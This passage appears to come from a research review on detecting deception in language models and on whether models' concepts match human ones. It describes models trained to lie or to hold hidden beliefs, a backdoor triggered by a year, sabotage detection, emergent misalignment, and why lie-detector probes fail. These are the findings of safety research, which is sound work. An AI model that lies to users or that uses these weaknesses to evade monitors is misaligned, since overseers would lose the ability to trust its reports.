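These probes mostly classified statements that researchers had written. To catch a lie, a probe has to classify a false statement that the model itself writes despite knowing the truth. Researchers can create test cases by training models to answer falsely in one context, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) did. But a model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. The model would not be lying in either case, so a lie detector would be right not to flag the answer.

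In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found little evidence that most existing test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They trained 13 new models that reason in writing before answering, and kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One of these models believes that its user is a woman. It writes that it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly, but uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French.

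They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie by a prompt | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

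The first probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers (0.75 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5), so its poor result was partly due to a threshold that had been set on ordinary text and no longer fitted. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the researchers had selected those cases by reading the same reasoning. This problem is hard to avoid, because showing that a model is lying requires detecting its real belief in some way, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect.

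Cooney and colleagues also reran a well-known 2025 experiment. The original study reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several tools in an audit, but that nobody can yet use them to say with 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe something.

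Part of the reason is that probes still detect the wrong property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had models answer simple questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Probes could usually tell these answers from a normal assistant's true ones. But the two sets followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character's prompt.

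In another test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the probe gets everything backwards.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
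|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the older probes were apparently responding to obedience as well as truth. The yes-or-no detector had caught the planted fault triggered by the year 2024, but a version of it scored only 0.55 on the characters, even when each answer had its own prompt.

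The new probe is also linear. Its training data include cases where the prompt calls for a wrong answer, so the true answer differs from the obedient one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives similar advice and warns that a score below chance doesn't by itself show that a model has lost track of the truth. If the prompt calls for the truth in every training example, "true" and "what the prompt calls for" are the same label, and the probe may have learned the second.

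So the older failures probably came more from poor training data than from a lack of truth-related information in the activations. But fixing the data requires knowing which properties to separate from truth. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for such mix-ups almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 on the characters, which suggests that there are mix-ups they haven't found.

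Another approach uses much more varied data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation, labeled for whether the model knowingly said something false. It reports that these probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model never puts into words and that reading its written reasoning therefore can't reveal.

### One number behind sixteen answers

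Interpretationists would test for beliefs without examining the network's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single number can account for everything a model says and decides about an uncertain fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

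The model received 16 prompts for each case. In three, it had to state how likely the fact was, in different formats. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient or whether to take a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Taking that bet gives a higher average score than declining it if the chance of disease is above 20%.

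Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They assume that the probability of a "yes" to decision *j* follows

log(*P*ⱼ / (1 − *P*ⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼ log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

where αⱼ and βⱼ are fixed for each decision and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose that for the bet, β is 2 and α is 2.77, which puts the switching point at *z* = 0.2. The model would then take the bet about 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1.

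This restriction matters because, with no limit on how answers could depend on *z*, one number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tried two numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

To test the fit, they inferred *z* from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were far less accurate for much weaker models. The weaker models also tended to need a higher *z* before saying "yes" when the choice was framed as a bet, although the strongest model barely changed. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

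This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had consistent degrees of belief, at least about single facts of this kind. It doesn't show that they contain a belief, because *z* comes entirely from their outputs. Sixteen separate programs that each estimated a patient's risk from the same age and test results would also give answers that fit one number. Changing one program's estimate would leave the other 15 the same, whereas changing a shared belief would change all 16. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs an internal state.

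The number also would not expose a model that lied consistently. If a model acted as if the diamond were safe in all 16 answers, *z* would reflect the belief it was pretending to hold. A less consistent lie might show up as a poor fit. For example, the model that denied knowing its user's gender but translated as if it knew would be hard to describe with one number.

### The model, the conversation or the character

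Even if a number or a probe measures a belief, it may not be clear whose belief it is, because the same network can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's beliefs differ between conversations. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reasoning from another conversation about the same case still helped to predict a model's decisions, but usually less well than reasoning from the same conversation. So a model's belief depends partly on the network and partly on the conversation. If an auditor asks a fresh copy of a model about a plan, its answer may differ from the belief that guided the copy that made the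 plan.

Beliefs are harder to measure when a model is playing a character. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if the character would believe it. This definition suits a safety monitor, because a user who gets false medical advice is no better off if the model was in character. But it assumes that the model still holds the assistant's beliefs while playing the character.

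In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for beliefs in models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They also had the model assert each claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it maintained the claim. Another test asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

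Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it hardly changed how the model represented truth. The table compares three kinds of training on Llama 3.3. It reports the shift on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
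| Sample answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's values and outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that makes a model broadly misaligned | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The third row shows emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in many other ways. The comparison with the other rows is rough because they use different claims, while this row's shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. In a separate test with equal amounts of training, however, emergent misalignment also produced larger changes than playing a character did.

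Ordinary role-play therefore looks like acting. The model writes what Darwin would have written, but usually backs down when challenged, often while staying in character. The deeper training is harder to classify, because the model behaves as if it believed the claims while the probe's scores change only a little. The probe may also be measuring how plausible a statement sounds. Its scores predicted which claims the model would defend, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.21).

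Researchers have also implanted single facts. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, Slocum and others found in 2025 that fine-tuning can produce beliefs that behave much like ordinary knowledge, but that these beliefs break easily if they contradict basic facts about the world. Beliefs that behave like ordinary knowledge go deeper than the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which didn't carry over to what the model wrote about Rome. The beliefs in Cooney and colleagues' models fall between these two in depth. After training to believe that its user was a man or a woman, the better of the two base models acted on that belief in 78% of new situations where it was relevant.

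Even a perfect lie detector would not flag an implanted belief, because the model isn't lying when it states that belief. Training can also change how a model represents truth. In Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama model, the truth direction was about 55° from the original model's. Anyone using a truth probe would therefore have to recheck it after each round of training, using facts they were sure the model still knew.

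## Whether a model's concepts match ours

Truth probes and lie detectors start from a statement in human terms, such as "the diamond is in the vault". They can only work if something in the model corresponds to that statement. A model could have an accurate, coherent picture of the vault and still lack anything that corresponds to it, if the model's variables divide up the world differently from our concepts.

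A model's concepts are sometimes easy to translate into ours, as when Othello-GPT stored discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Other translations might be too long for anyone to find, or might not exist.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason for optimism. In its strongest form, it holds that most physical systems are easy to summarise, because only a tiny part of the information in their full state matters far away. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use, such as trees and temperatures, and that almost any mind that learns to predict the same world will end up with roughly the same ones. If so, a capable predictor would have a variable for the diamond for much the same reason that people have a word for it, and the owners would only have to find that variable.

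*Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates the idea with a gear. You can work out how far the gear has turned from any chunk of the metal. Once you know the rotation, you can't learn anything more about the atoms in a distant chunk from how the atoms in this one vibrate.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into a theorem. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent if

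P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a gas has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the exact states of the molecules in the left and right halves. The speeds of a million molecules are enough to estimate room temperature to within about a quarter of a degree, and each half contains vastly more than that, so you can work out the temperature almost exactly from either half. If you already know the temperature, you learn nothing about the molecules on the right from finding a fast one on the left. Temperature therefore meets both conditions, at least approximately.

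Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob, who could be an AI, uses other variables. You can work out the average speed of the molecules on the right from the left half, so the two halves share that information. If Bob's variables account for everything the halves share, they must contain it, and Alice can calculate the temperature from them. She only has to multiply by a constant if Bob stores the average squared speed, but if he stores the state of every molecule on the left, she has to average over all of them.

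Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob can store the full state of either half, so Alice can be sure of a translation only for variables that each half determines by itself.

This result shows when a translation exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple or that anyone can find it. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to divide them, and many pairs of parts have no natural latent. The claim that summaries are small needs separate support. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that Wentworth has sometimes cited an earlier result, the Telephone theorem, for this claim, although that theorem doesn't limit a summary's size.

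In the vault, the variable that the theorem would help the owners translate depends on the choice of parts. Two chunks of the diamond would each show that it is a diamond. But the predictor learns from footage, which looks the same whether the stone is real or a perfect fake. Two stretches of footage would each determine only whether something on the pedestal looks like a diamond, so the theorem would help the owners translate that variable rather than whether the diamond is there.

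### Measuring whether models converge

If the hypothesis is right, models trained differently should develop similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that this is happening. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then calculated the fraction of the ten that matched, so four matches gave a score of 0.4.

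Better language models overlapped more with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find the simplest of them. But the overlap scores reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01, and the researchers leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Later work has questioned the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled which captions went with which pictures to see what scores chance alone would produce.

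One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

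Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the agreement is even that detailed. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may both match one car with another because there are few cars to choose from. With millions of pictures, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely.

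So vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The shared categories don't help the vault's owners much, since a diamond and a good fake belong to the same one.

Models can have highly similar representations without any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that a simplified kind of network converges perfectly. But most solutions with the lowest possible loss don't share a representation, so the convergence must come from how training picks among them, not from the task alone.

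Similarity also can't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If an internal state is active for both diamonds and convincing fakes, it could stand for "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or stand for "diamond or convincing fake" and always be right. Two models' representations could match perfectly and both stand for "diamond or convincing fake".

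Most of these comparisons are also between models, and the models learned from photographs and text that people made. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems may contribute to the convergence. A better test would use a system trained without human data.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on its network for a wide range of human chess concepts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Many of these concepts became much easier to decode as AlphaZero trained. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than the comparisons of pictures and captions, although the rules of chess already gave AlphaZero the board,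 the pieces and the aim of the game.

The match wasn't complete, and greater skill didn't always improve it. Probes for the threat score used by the chess engine Stockfish became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it became stronger still. McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe rated White's chances too highly, White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's evaluation may already have included the capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the board as it stood.

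In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they searched for a direction in the activations that was stronger along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than along the worse lines it had evaluated.

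They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if an earlier version of the network improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept was novel if patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did. This test removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report these results:

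| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each round | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but the numbers are small and there was no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves. At least one concept wasn't taught successfully. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle based on that concept before the lesson, but missed it in another afterwards.

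The study makes it plausible that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts from a machine. It doesn't show what share they could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that were teachable. Many of the rejected candidates may also have been familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position, so the 97.6% isn't an estimate of the share of concepts that people can't understand.

The players also had advantages that the vault's owners would lack. They were among the best in the world at the task, and they could check their answers against AlphaZero's moves. They learned the concepts from examples, without definitions. Schut and colleagues say these concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so even a player who has learned one might not be able to write it into a safety rule.

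### Following the same object in different ways

A more capable system might track the same object we do using different variables. Suppose two employees at a company are locating its delivery van, one with a satellite tracker and the other from the timetable and the driver's habits. On an ordinary day they give the same answer, and a simple rule translates the timetable into a position on the map. If someone steals the van, the rule will give the position where the van should have been.

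A predictor could track the diamond the way the second employee tracks the van, using variables that correlate with the diamond's presence in every case people have labelled. A translation fitted to those cases would fail during an unusual theft, even though the predictor and the people had been tracking the same diamond.

The theorem about natural latents is a partial reply. Two people who see the stolen van will report similar locations, and the timetable can't explain why they agree. A system that predicted both reports well would need a variable for where the van was. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to represent ordinary objects whose effects show up in many places.

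Limits on memory push a system towards short summaries, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but a system with more memory could keep details that people throw away, so there is less reason to expect a simple translation. The probes for Stockfish's threats fit this picture, since AlphaZero matched the human formula less well as it got stronger, though that may only mean that AlphaZero had outgrown a crude formula.

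### Harm and consent

If a model shares our concepts of diamonds, vans and temperatures, that is only weak evidence that it shares concepts such as harm and consent. A diamond can be recognized from any large piece of it, but consent doesn't leave similar evidence throughout a scene. Footage of an operation may be identical whether or not the patient consented. Consent may depend on a conversation the day before, and on whether the patient understood it and felt free to refuse.

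Facts about the conversation may not settle the matter either. People disagree about how much a patient has to understand, and the age at which someone can consent varies from country to country. A system could predict everything that happens in the hospital and still differ from us on which cases count as consent, because that depends on what people care about. The experiments on convergence barely test such concepts. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

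Language models have an advantage here, since they learn from a great deal of writing about harm and consent. To predict that writing, a model has to follow how people use the words, so it will probably apply them sensibly in familiar cases. But "the patient consented", "the form was valid" and "most people would say the patient consented" nearly always go together in text. A model could use any of the three and behave the same way until it met a new kind of case where they differed. Checking for consent may also be harder than opening a vault to check for a diamond, because people may first have to decide what they mean by consent.

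### Which strategies need a match

A strategy that uses a human concept to pick out something inside the model requires the model to have a matching concept. An honest reporter requires a match for each question people ask. Retargeting a search requires a match for the new goal, and it has to hold in the odd cases a powerful search will find. A safety specification written over a learned world model has the same problem. None of these strategies requires the whole model to be readable. A match for "the door is locked" is much easier to get than one for "nobody is harmed".

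Debate, human feedback and process supervision need only a judge who understands the output, and the judge may not have to share the concept the model used to produce it. The grandmasters missed many of AlphaZero's moves, but after seeing its calculations they could often explain why a move was strong. Judges would have more trouble with a question about consent, because they would also have to know what counts as a right answer.

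Some methods don't need a model's concepts to match ours. Q-learning can disregard interruptions when learning which actions to take, and an anomaly detector looks for unusual processing without interpreting it. People still have to decide when to interrupt the system and what to do when the detector raises an alarm.
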